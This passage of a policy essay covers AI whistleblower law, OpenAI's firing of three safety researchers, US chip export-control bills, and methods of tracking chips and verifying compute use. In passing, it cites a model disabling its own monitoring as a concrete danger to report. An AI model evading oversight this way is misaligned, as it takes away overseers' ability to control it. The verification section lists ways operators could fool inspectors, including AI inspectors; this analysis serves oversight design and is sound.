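SB 53 is stronger on reports inside the company. Large developers must run an anonymous channel for covered employees who believe in good faith that there is a danger. The company must update the employee every month on its response. It must also give its officers and directors a quarterly summary (Greenberg Traurig, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, 2025), which would make it hard for them to claim later that they had not been told. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish yearly summaries of whistleblower reports (Fisher Phillips, *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*).

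Companies have to tell their staff about these rights but don't have to publish their internal procedures. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders who want to raise concerns, is campaigning for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Without a published policy, outsiders can't check, for example, who handles a complaint about a senior executive.

The federal bill would protect many more people. Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced the U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties, including Amy Klobuchar and Josh Hawley. The Senate sent it to a committee the same day, and Legisletter's *S. 1792* lists no action since. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

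In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for the AI Whistleblower Initiative and a partner group, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but identify several gaps. The most serious is in the clause on dangers, which applies only if the company failed "to appropriately respond". An employee would have to prove that the danger was real and that the response was inadequate, and the company could point to almost any response in its defence. Gitau and colleagues know of no similar condition in federal whistleblower law.

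The bill also doesn't specify whether back pay includes equity. Gitau and colleagues cite figures that put an Anthropic engineer's median pay at about $557,000 a year, with equity making up 44% to 57% of it. If a court excluded equity, double back pay would be 86% to 112% of what the engineer had lost, so the doubling would do little to deter a company. Employees on work visas risk even more, because losing an employer's sponsorship can force them to leave the country.

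The EU instead relies on its general whistleblower directive of 2019, which since 2 August 2026 has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The directive covers only breaches, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so someone who reports a serious danger that the company is ignoring can often describe it as a breach. The AI Office has opened a reporting channel, which Gitau and colleagues call the first in the world to specialise in AI. Unlike either American text, the directive also protects people who go public if the authorities don't act in time or the danger is imminent. It is much less useful to an employee in San Francisco, who can write to the AI Office but is unlikely to get her job back under European law if she is fired for it.

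### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR's outside investigation. OpenAI and the three former employees disagree about why they were fired.

OpenAI says the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said each had broken its rules more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the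 design of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company has good reason to protect. OpenAI has not published the details.

The researchers say the reasons OpenAI gave them were pretexts. Korbak says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR but gave no examples and never put the objection in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang says the company's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it (Forlini 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

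In a joint letter, the three also denied leaking concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor its latest Astra model. They feared the company would use the dismissals to justify giving METR less access. OpenAI replied that it strongly agreed with their recommendations and still wanted outside evaluators. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

OpenAI had faced a similar dispute before. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom it fired in 2024, said the company treated it as a leak when he shared a document on safety and security with outside researchers for comment. Mowshowitz stresses in *OpenAI #8* that this is Aschenbrenner's own account. In both cases, the employees have made detailed public claims and the company has made only general ones, which is not enough to decide who is right.

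### Whether the law protects talking to an evaluator

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Nolan quotes, knows of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organisations and thinks there "probably shouldn't be" one. SB 53 would not have covered the researchers' conversations with METR, because METR is neither a government authority nor part of OpenAI. The federal bill has the same limitation. Under the EU directive, a private conversation with an evaluator is neither a report to an authority nor a public disclosure. The right-to-warn letter called for a channel to an independent expert organisation, but none of the three measures includes one.

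SB 53 might still have protected any of the researchers who had warned a manager that OpenAI's activities posed a catastrophic risk. If the researcher could show that the warning contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the person anyway for legitimate reasons. A court could then examine the violations that OpenAI has described only in general terms. But none of the three has publicly described such a warning, and Wang's dispute about email access might have nothing to do with safety reporting.

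Bullock's caution makes sense for groups that an employee chooses herself, since they may have no duty to keep secrets. It applies less to an evaluator whom the company has invited in under a confidentiality agreement. Illinois will soon require yearly audits, and Amodei wants outside evaluators working inside every frontier company. These auditors and evaluators will learn less if employees think they could be fired for a badly chosen sentence. A narrow rule could protect employees who truthfully answer an authorised evaluator's questions on the subject of the evaluation, while leaving companies free to punish other leaks.

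Evaluators need protection too. Gitau and colleagues point out that someone testing a model for an outside organisation may discover that the developer has reported only its best results, yet the federal bill wouldn't cover her because she doesn't work for the developer. They want Congress to protect anyone with written permission to use a company's unreleased systems. The Supreme Court made a similar extension in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), when it held that protection for people who report fraud at public companies also covers employees of those companies' contractors.

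### Why this measure attracts so little disagreement

All three of the joint or institutional lists compared earlier include whistleblower protection. It places little burden on honest companies and forbids no research. It also reveals information that would otherwise stay hidden, because companies have reasons to keep bad news to themselves and regulators can't ask about problems they have never heard of. People who doubt that AI is dangerous can support it as a way to find out whether they are wrong.

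Moderates and pessimists would probably use these protections for different things. Moderates want companies to keep their promises, so a report that a company skipped the tests in its safety framework helps them. Pessimists mainly object that building superintelligence is too dangerous even if every company keeps its promises. An employee who reported only that objection to the attorney general might lose her protection, because a court could find the danger too general to be "specific and substantial". She would be safer reporting something concrete, such as a model that had disabled its monitoring.

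### Objections

Companies worry that employees will leak secrets to rivals. The two American texts limit this risk by protecting only reports made to the government or within the company. Since 2016, federal trade secret law has also let people give trade secrets to officials in confidence to report a suspected violation of the law. The risk is greater with public disclosures, which Gitau and colleagues want Congress to protect when other channels fail. They would exclude classified information but don't mention trade secrets. Pessimists who fear the spread of algorithms would also want an exception for technical methods.

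An employee who expects to lose her job might also file a report in bad faith to make herself harder to fire. Gitau and colleagues propose presuming retaliation whenever an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of her report, which would make such reports more tempting. The employer could rebut the presumption, and the employee would still need to reasonably believe what she reported. Experience with corporate fraud suggests that wrongly rejected claims can be at least as big a problem. Of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary. Congress later extended the law to subsidiaries.

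The last objection is that people will stop speaking frankly at work if any colleague might pass their words to the attorney general. A researcher might avoid writing down a half-formed worry about a model, and the company would find the fault later. But dismissals can have the same effect, and the three OpenAI researchers say their dismissals have already made former colleagues afraid to speak. Protecting internal reports, as SB 53 does, should help because an employee can take a worry to a manager first without risking her job.

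## Chip export controls and the different reasons for supporting them

Chip export controls limit what companies and countries can build by restricting who can buy the chips used to train and run frontier AI models. The United States has great power over this trade because a few companies in America and allied countries dominate almost every step of making those chips.

### The supply chain

| Step | Main companies | What a government can forbid | How Chinese companies can get round it |
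|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | ASML (Netherlands), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Selling the machines or their parts, and servicing them | Stockpiling; buying older machines that are still legal |
| Foundries, the factories that make chips to order | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), SMIC (China) | Making advanced chips for Chinese customers | Ordering through a front company |
| Chip designers | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon (US), Huawei (China) | Selling finished chips to China | Smuggling |
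| Cloud operators, which rent out computing time | Data-centre companies in many countries | Renting advanced chips to Chinese customers | Renting where no rule applies |

A ban on selling finished chips to China takes effect immediately, but it matters less as China learns to make its own. Controls on chipmaking machines take longer to have an effect because China can keep using the machines it already owns, but these controls limit its chip production for years.

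The most important machines are ASML's lithography systems, which print circuit patterns on silicon with ultraviolet light. China can't buy the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet light. It can still import many older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, and its foundries make advanced chips with them by printing a layer in several passes. The manufacturers' engineers have to service these machines constantly. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that favours tough policies towards China, thinks ending this servicing could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years.

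Cloud access is the hardest step to control because a Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, leaving no shipment for customs officers to inspect.

### American policy since 2022

In October 2022 the Biden administration stopped sales of the most powerful AI chips to China and restricted sales of chipmaking machines. Nvidia designed weaker chips that stayed under the limits, and when officials tightened the limits a year later, it designed another, the H20. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) criticizes officials for taking months to act on warnings about chips like these, but concludes that the controls still slowed China substantially by raising its costs. President Trump changed direction in December 2025, saying Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has over six times the processing power of the H20, according to the Council on Foreign Relations'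 *China's AI Chip Deficit*. According to Lawfare, the administration reasoned that America gains more by selling chips, with a 25% tariff for the Treasury, than by leaving the market to Chinese manufacturers.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) notes that new licensing rules reopened H200 sales in January 2026, just as Congress was growing more interested in restricting cloud access. The institute thought this "sent mixed signals" about U.S. goals.

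As of December 2026, officials consider H200 sales case by case, and Nvidia can't sell China its newer Blackwell chips. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s. Chinese companies still get advanced chips in other ways. On 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that smugglers had taken computers containing Nvidia chips into China. *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Nvidia tried to inspect shipments to Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and stopped selling to it after being refused access to some of the boxes. Nvidia says it has no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is investigating.

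Cloud access may matter more. The White House has said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3, which it considered China's best model, on cutting-edge Nvidia chips in Thailand. Fist and colleagues report this and note that such access is legal. They also say the government has chosen not to enforce rules against foundries making chips for companies that may be fronts for Chinese buyers.

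### The bills attached to the defence bill

Congress has passed a defence authorisation bill every year for more than half a century, so legislators like to attach other measures to it. Three export-control bills are due to go into this year's. The Chip Security Act would make exporters track where their chips go, and the other two would restrict sales.

The AI OVERWATCH Act covers sales to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and to companies anywhere with a parent company based in one of them. The text in the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), as Republican Jim Banks and five co-sponsors introduced it in April, would do five main things:

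- Require a separate licence for each export of an advanced data-centre AI chip, and cancel existing licences.
- Make officials send Congress every licence they propose to grant at least 30 days in advance. They would have to certify that the buyer won't help a hostile military and that the sale won't harm America's lead in installed computing power.
- Freeze all licences until 14 days after the government gives Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy".
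- Forbid licences for the most powerful chips altogether.
- Let trusted American companies send chips to most other countries without a licence, as long as they keep control of them and keep most of their computing power in the United States.

The fourth rule applies above a performance score of 21,000. The H200 scores just under 16,000, so officials could still license it, while Blackwell chips would be banned. Any chip that first went on sale after 1 January 2026 would face a much lower limit.

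The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would give the government 60 days to list the chipmaking machines and Chinese factories that matter most. The government would also have to press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to adopt matching controls on all of China. If an ally had not done so after 150 days, the United States would impose the controls itself, claiming authority over foreign machines that contain any American content. Officials could extend that deadline once, by up to 90 days. Fist and colleagues think the most important change would be a China-wide ban on immersion DUV machines, the more advanced type of DUV equipment.

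Negotiators have since changed both bills. According to Faisal, the package would ban Blackwell sales for at least 18 months, whereas the Senate bill's ban had no end date. In January, a House committee voted 42 to 2 for a version that would last at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026). The package also covers remote access to chips in foreign data centres. It would let ASML and others service restricted machines in China with American permission, instead of banning this outright.

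In July, Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the defence bill, as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). He was the last congressional negotiator whose approval the package needed, and negotiators expected to publish the final text that month. Both chambers still have to pass the bill, and Trump has to sign it.

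### How large the American advantage is

Most arguments for the controls depend on how far they hold China back. Estimates of this vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) and *Why America Wins*, from Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, both give figures, as does the Institute for Progress, where Fist and Khan work.

| Source | What it compares | American advantage |
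|---|---|---|
| Fist and colleagues | Compute that companies can use now | About 10 times |
| Fist and colleagues | Production of AI computing power | 50–100 times |
| Fist and colleagues | Compute that companies could use under tighter controls | Well over 100 times |
| Institute for Progress | Compute from chips made in 2026, with no exports or smuggling | 21–49 times |
| Institute for Progress | The same, in an earlier estimate | 31 times |
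| Institute for Progress | The same, if America sold China a cut-down Blackwell chip | Under 4 times |
| Anthropic, citing an unnamed study | Compute available if America strengthened its controls | About 11 times |
| AI Futures Project | Share of advanced chips in 2024: 75% against 15% | 5 times |

The estimates for tighter controls differ by a factor of about ten. Anthropic predicts in its study that stronger controls would give American companies roughly the advantage that Fist and colleagues say they already have. The higher estimate probably assumes that the government blocks licensed sales, smuggling, front companies and cloud rentals all at once, which no administration has come close to doing. Fist's institute also campaigns for the controls, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies they hold back. The AI Futures Project has less at stake, and its estimate of the existing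 advantage is the lowest, but it counted chips by country and did so two years earlier.

All these sources agree that the United States is well ahead. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* points out that the leading Chinese developers still rely mainly on Nvidia chips. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027.

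A large advantage in chips produces only a modest lead in time. Fist and colleagues estimate that American models are about eight months ahead of Chinese ones, and that raising the compute advantage from 10 times to well over 100 would add only "several months". They cite an industry estimate that the United States could gain about seven more months by stopping Chinese companies from training their models on the output of American ones, a practice called distillation. If these measures were combined with better protection against theft and more American data centres, they think the lead could exceed two years.

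### Four arguments for the controls

The first argument for export controls is that a longer lead gives America time to make AI safe. Anthropic argues that when Chinese rivals are close behind, companies feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments hesitate to regulate. It also thinks Chinese developers take fewer precautions. It says only 3 of the 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025.

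This argument assumes that controls lengthen the lead, that extra months make AI safer, and that American companies would use those months for safety. Amodei and MIRI disagree about the second assumption, but the third looks weakest. American companies also race each other, and an eight-month lead over China has not stopped them. Anthropic's pause on releases in November shows that one company can hold back, but its rivals remain free to continue. Controls would therefore need to come with something like Amodei's speed limit in the United States.

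How much time a lead provides also depends on what Chinese companies do when American ones slow down. If they kept going at the same pace, they would close an eight-month lead in eight months. But companies that rely on distilling American models would have fewer new ones to copy, so the lead might last longer.

Another argument for the controls is that fewer chips would slow AI development everywhere. Its main premise is that computing power drives AI progress, and Kokotajlo told TIME that computing power is "arguably the single biggest driver". Pessimists can use this argument without trusting whoever is in the lead. But it also requires the world's total supply of computing power to fall, and a ban on selling chips to China may not achieve that. TSMC can make only so many advanced chips, and American companies will buy those that China can't. The AI OVERWATCH Act requires officials to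 certify that a sale to China won't leave Americans short of chips. A ban on selling chipmaking machines to China is more likely to reduce the total, because it stops Chinese foundries from making chips that would have added to the supply.

Controls could also help enforce the moratorium that Barnett and Scher have in mind. Inspectors could notice a forbidden project if they knew where most advanced chips were, and export controls help by keeping most of the world's supply with known buyers. This use of controls depends on inspectors being able to find nearly all the chips, not on one country leading.

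Export controls can make it harder for inspectors to know where chips are. High prices in China make smuggling worthwhile, and inspectors know least about smuggled chips. A widely evaded ban may therefore leave more chips hidden than licensed sales to a known data centre would. This is one reason to combine the ban with tracking.

Finally, controls could give the United States something to bargain with. Fist and colleagues expect a longer lead to increase American leverage in talks about AI risk, and Anthropic thinks talks with China are most promising when America is well ahead. Using controls this way assumes that Beijing wants American technology or fears falling further behind, that Washington would offer a deal, and that the president could deliver it. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* says that under the bill no future administration could undo the controls on its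 own. This would make the threat of controls more credible but an offer to lift them less credible.

| Argument | Can a pessimist use it? | Can a moderate use it? | Does it assume the US should win a race? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A longer lead can be spent on safety | Only if the time goes into arranging a halt | Yes | It must stay ahead, but need not go as fast as it can |
| Fewer chips slow the total pace | Yes, if total supply falls | Partly, because a moderate also wants AI's benefits to arrive | No |
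| Fewer, traceable chips make an agreement enforceable | Yes | Yes, for an agreement on pacing | No |
| Controls give bargaining power | Yes, if America would bargain for a halt | Yes | It must be ahead when talks begin |

Many of the package's supporters want America to win the AI race. Scott opened the hearing on 3 December by saying there would be "a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Warren, who co-sponsored the AI OVERWATCH Act, said a few minutes later that Congress needed to rein in "unlimited development" of AI. She added that, whatever people thought of AI regulation, she hadn't met any American who wanted the Chinese military to have American AI.

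Pessimists who join this alliance have to support a bill that partly conflicts with their aims. The first required element of its "Victory Strategy" is a plan to win the AI race. The exemption for trusted American companies would also make it easier for them to build data centres abroad, which a later halt would have to cover.

### Objections

Some people fear that controls worsen the rivalry and make a treaty harder to reach. In July a spokesman for the Chinese embassy told the United States to "stop blocking and hobbling Chinese companies" (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). An embassy would say this whether or not its government was willing to negotiate about AI, so the statement is weak evidence for this fear. But the worry is reasonable. A country that is behind might welcome an agreement that kept the gap from growing, or it might refuse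 to sign away its chance to catch up. Anthropic expects the first response and gives little evidence for it.

Another common objection is that controls push China to build its own chips. The Trump administration used this argument to defend H200 sales. Anthropic answers that Beijing launched its big semiconductor programmes years before the controls. The Institute for Progress adds that Huawei can't make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, so American chips would add to China's total instead of replacing Chinese ones. It expects Beijing to keep reserving part of the market for domestic chips in any case. Both replies seem right for the next few years.

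The pessimist case for chip export controls is less convincing over the decades that a halt to AI development might have to last. A government can now restrict most of the world's supply of frontier hardware through a few companies like ASML and TSMC. If China built a complete supply chain of its own, enforcing a halt would depend much more on Beijing's consent. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told a House committee in April 2026 that China was seeking to localise nearly every part of chip production. Selling China a few generations of Nvidia chips probably wouldn't change that aim. Controls on chipmaking machines should delay its progress, but a pessimist can't count on today's chokepoints lasting.

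Someone who fears catastrophe might also oppose the controls because they make Chinese researchers look for methods that need fewer chips. Chan says limited access to compute is one reason Chinese companies concentrate on efficiency. Anthropic doubts that efficiency can make up for their shortage of compute, since finding better algorithms also takes a lot of computing power. That addresses the worry that China will catch up, but not a pessimist's fear that efficient methods will make a halt harder to enforce, especially as Chinese companies often publish their models for anyone to download.

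Another complaint is that the controls slow only China. That is the purpose for people who want America to win, but a pessimist would see it as a serious limitation, because American companies are closest to superintelligence and the controls leave them free to continue. Chan also says that Chinese policymakers and companies care mostly about other AI races, such as spreading AI through the economy and putting it into machines. If he is right, American companies have less reason to fear that China will reach superintelligence first, and controls that supporters describe as part of a race may help to create that race.

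The cost to industry is easier to measure. Faisal reports that Nvidia made $2.4 billion in China last quarter from less advanced chips and has told investors not to expect revenue there. Nvidia can't sell Blackwell chips to China now, so a ban on them would cost it little at first. The Dutch company ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year, so the MATCH Act could hurt it more than the AI OVERWATCH Act hurts Nvidia. That gives the Dutch government a reason to resist, and any halt would need its cooperation too.

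Some proposals fall between a ban and open sales. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* describes an administration plan to sell chips about 18 months behind the best ones, so the limit would rise as technology improved. Critics reply that even an older American chip can beat China's best. The H200 has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's 910C and 50% more memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip moves data to and from its memory. A moving limit would keep China behind but let its total computing power grow every year, so it would suit people who want to preserve the American lead but not those who want the whole field to slow down.

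### Trading the controls for a slowdown

Supporters of chip export controls would give different advice, depending on their reasons, if China offered to slow its frontier AI development under inspection in return for American chips and a matching American slowdown.

Scott would presumably refuse, because the deal would give up the lead he wants. Someone who wants bargaining power should welcome the offer, since leverage is useful only if someone eventually uses it. A moderate who values the lead as time for safety work could also accept in principle, because a mutual slowdown would provide that time without America having to stay ahead. But the lead also protects against cheating. The Institute for Progress estimated that selling China cut-down Blackwell chips would reduce the American advantage in new compute from 31 times to less than 4 times. China would keep those chips even if it then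 broke the agreement.

A pessimist might be more willing than a moderate to relax export controls in exchange for a slowdown covering both the United States and China, since the slowdown would do more than any export control to reduce the danger. She would still want to keep the controls on chipmaking machines, because China could use the machines to make chips that no inspector had counted, while the United States could record every finished chip it sold. Her safest offer might be to let Chinese companies rent American chips in monitored data centres outside China, where the operators could cut them off as soon as inspectors found a violation. Congress now wants to restrict this kind of cloud access.

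The AI OVERWATCH Act could make it hard for a president to offer China chips in exchange for a slowdown. Under the Senate text, officials would have to certify that each sale wouldn't harm America's advantage over China in installed computing power. Any sale big enough to interest Beijing would probably fail that test, so the president would first have to persuade Congress to change the law.

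## Tracking chips and checking their use

An export ban works only if officials find out when someone breaks it, and an agreement to slow or stop AI would need inspectors who know far more than customs officers do. A government needs different tools to find out who owns a chip, where it is and what it is computing.

| Question | Tool | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the chip? | A registry of chips and their owners | Whether the owner still has it |
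| Where is it? | Location verification | Who is using it, perhaps over the internet from another country |
| What is it computing? | Compute verification | What undeclared chips are doing |

Moonshot AI reportedly trained Kimi K3 on chips in Thailand. A registry could have identified the chips' owner, and a location check could have confirmed that they were in Thailand, but neither would have revealed that a Chinese company was using them to train a frontier model.

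### Chip registries

Chip designers know whom they sell to, so much of the information for a registry already exists. Fist and colleagues want the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, to make sure chipmakers know their customers and then collect the records in one place. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by MIRI researchers Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), gives the tracking of shipments through manufacturers and distributors its highest rating for technological readiness.

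Resale is the registry's weak point. Smuggling usually starts with a legal export to a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia, as the researcher Erich Grunewald explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Smugglers then relabel the chips and ship them to China, and the shell company disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. The registry would keep listing the Malaysian owner until someone checked whether the chips were still there.

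### How a ping limits where a chip can be

GPS doesn't help much, because its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake. Most proposals rely instead on the time a message takes to reach the chip and come back:

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key in its hardware and sends back the result.
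3. The server checks the signature, which only that key could have produced. Nobody could have prepared the reply in advance, because the number is new.
4. The server converts the delay into a maximum distance.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 20 milliseconds, the signal had at most 10 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 2,000 km. It is probably much closer, since cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to sign its reply.

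A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. Delay therefore can't make a chip in Beijing look as if it is in Malaysia. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that deliberate delay would widen the range of possible locations, perhaps to the whole globe, giving regulators a reason to look closer. A slow reply doesn't prove that anyone has moved the chip, though, because network faults also cause delays.

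Whether 2,000 km is precise enough depends on where the server is. A circle of that radius around Kuala Lumpur excludes Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, but includes the southern tip of the Chinese island of Hainan. A reply within 5 milliseconds would put the chip within 500 km and rule out China. More servers also help, because the chip has to be inside every server's circle. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* describes a system with a dozen or more servers. The calculation assumes that the signal went through fibre. Radio signals travel faster, at about 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious regulator would take a 20-millisecond reply to mean that the chip is within 3,000 km, a circle that includes Shenzhen.

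A successful ping shows that something holding the chip's key replied from inside the circle at that moment. It doesn't identify the building or the user, and someone could move the chip the next day. If the owner disconnects a chip from the internet, the regulator learns only that it has stopped replying. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* concludes that location verification would give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, but that its shortcomings have received too little attention.

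CSET still thinks the most practical approach is to use pings and follow up leads with physical inspections. It wants a single body to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. To avoid conflicts of interest, an independent operator certified by BIS would run the servers. The cost seems manageable. Transformer cites estimates of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total, and less than $1 million to update the chips' built-in software. By comparison, a Financial Times investigation found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips secretly reached China in three months.

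### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, part of the defence-bill package, would make location checks a condition of exporting advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* (2026).

Under the committee's text, the Commerce Department would have one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip that someone exports or transfers abroad. The department would choose which mechanism to require. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a later version that the bill's sponsor offered for the defence bill in June, gives these options:

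- Periodic audits or inventories at the place where the chips are supposed to be.
- Periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company or another that the department considers reliable.
- Pings from a trusted landmark server.
- Any other method that shows "with significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip.

The department could therefore comply without ever requiring a ping. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that the text requires only "periodic" inspections. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can bring chips back for the day or hide ones that shouldn't be there. Nuclear inspectors make surprise visits for this reason.

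Rehman also thinks the deadlines are far too slow. The original bill, from May 2025, gave the department 180 days to require basic mechanisms. With a one-year limit, a law enacted this month might not affect chips until December 2027. Stronger mechanisms could take about four years, because the department would have two years to assess them and up to two more to require them. Officials could move faster than these limits require.

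The bill would also allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. Rehman wants to make this compulsory, partly because the records could help to verify a future treaty. The committee's text required a rule under which companies would tell BIS when a check failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be. Huizenga's June amendment says only that the rule "may" include this.

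### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored it, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said otherwise. He recalls their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Newsroom America's summary of the interview, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), adds that Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

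Foster's account is second-hand, but other evidence supports it. Engineers have demonstrated ping-based checks on Nvidia's H100 chips using servers from Google's cloud service. A compute security expert told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows the necessary key is already in its processors. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* reports that independent experts agreed with Foster that much of the technology already exists. The committee's text also allows on-site audits, which need no new technology.

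It is fairer to call the system untested than infeasible. A demonstration with a cooperative owner doesn't show how it would perform against a smuggler with physical access to the chip and plenty of time to tamper with it.

### Checking what chips compute

Knowing where chips are is enough to enforce an export ban, but to enforce limits on training or automated research, inspectors need to know what the chips are doing. Companies and governments won't let inspectors in if that exposes trade secrets or classified work, so researchers are working on several methods of checking chip use without revealing either.

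A sealed part of the processor, called a trusted execution environment, can record what code a chip is running and sign that record. As the Washington think tank CNAS (2024) explains, inspectors can trust this record without the user revealing sensitive data.

Inspectors can also re-run random samples of a data centre's work and compare the results with its records. Fist and colleagues liken this to a tax audit, where the risk of a check deters cheating even though nobody examines every receipt. If 1% of the jobs in the records were really something forbidden, an inspector who re-ran 300 random jobs would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of catching at least one, whether the data centre ran a million jobs or a billion. But the operator has to hand over the complete records before learning which jobs the inspector will pick, and re-running samples can't catch work that was left out of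 the records.

Power and network monitoring could help find undeclared work. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy and exchanging data for weeks, while answering customers' questions produces a more uneven pattern. Meters outside the chips could record these differences without help from chipmakers. They could also show that a data centre was using more electricity than its declared work could explain. Network controls could go further. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses verifying how a cluster of chips is set up and, if the risks justify it, limiting how many chips an operator can connect.

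Finally, a trusted AI system could inspect the other side's code and data, report only whether the operator had broken the agreement, and then wipe its memory. Pessimists have a particular reason to distrust this method, because they doubt that anyone can align a capable AI system.

| Method | How far it has got | How an operator might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed reports | Current chips have basic versions, which need large improvements | Tamper with the hardware |
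| Re-running samples | No mature system | Leave work out of the records |
| Power and network monitoring | Early evidence suggests that telling honest workloads apart is easy | Disguise one kind of work as another |
| AI inspectors | No mature system | Trick the inspector with prepared text |
| Cryptographic proofs of what a model did | They work, but are far too slow for frontier models | Run other work on chips outside the proof |

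Fist and colleagues want inspectors to combine methods and check that the results agree, because evading several methods at once is harder than evading one. For example, inspectors checking a sample might miss a false entry in the records, but the entry would also have to match the power readings.

### A small field and a proposed consortium

Fist and colleagues write that, by some optimistic counts, "barely 50 people" in the world are working on AI verification. The price of hardware is part of the problem. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a good cluster for testing prototypes might cost tens of millions. Companies also have little commercial reason to build tools for an agreement that doesn't exist yet.

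Fist and colleagues propose an AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by industry and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. It would decide what governments and companies need to verify and by when, pay technical teams, arrange shared hardware and eventually coordinate building a fully verifiable data centre. Philanthropists could start it alone, but Fist and colleagues think the leading companies may not cooperate closely without the government. They admit that American leadership could make other countries trust the results less, but think speed matters more.

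The consortium would also run a contest in cheating and detecting it. Each team would get a small cluster and sign a mock agreement, such as a promise to run finished models but not train new ones. Teams could win prizes by breaking the agreement undetected or by proving that another team had broken it. This seems a good way to find weaknesses early, though no contest would match the effort a national intelligence service might make. Some promises may be impossible to verify. Fist and colleagues give the example of a rule that companies may use a certain kind of training only to improve alignment, which would require inspectors to judge the purpose of the work.

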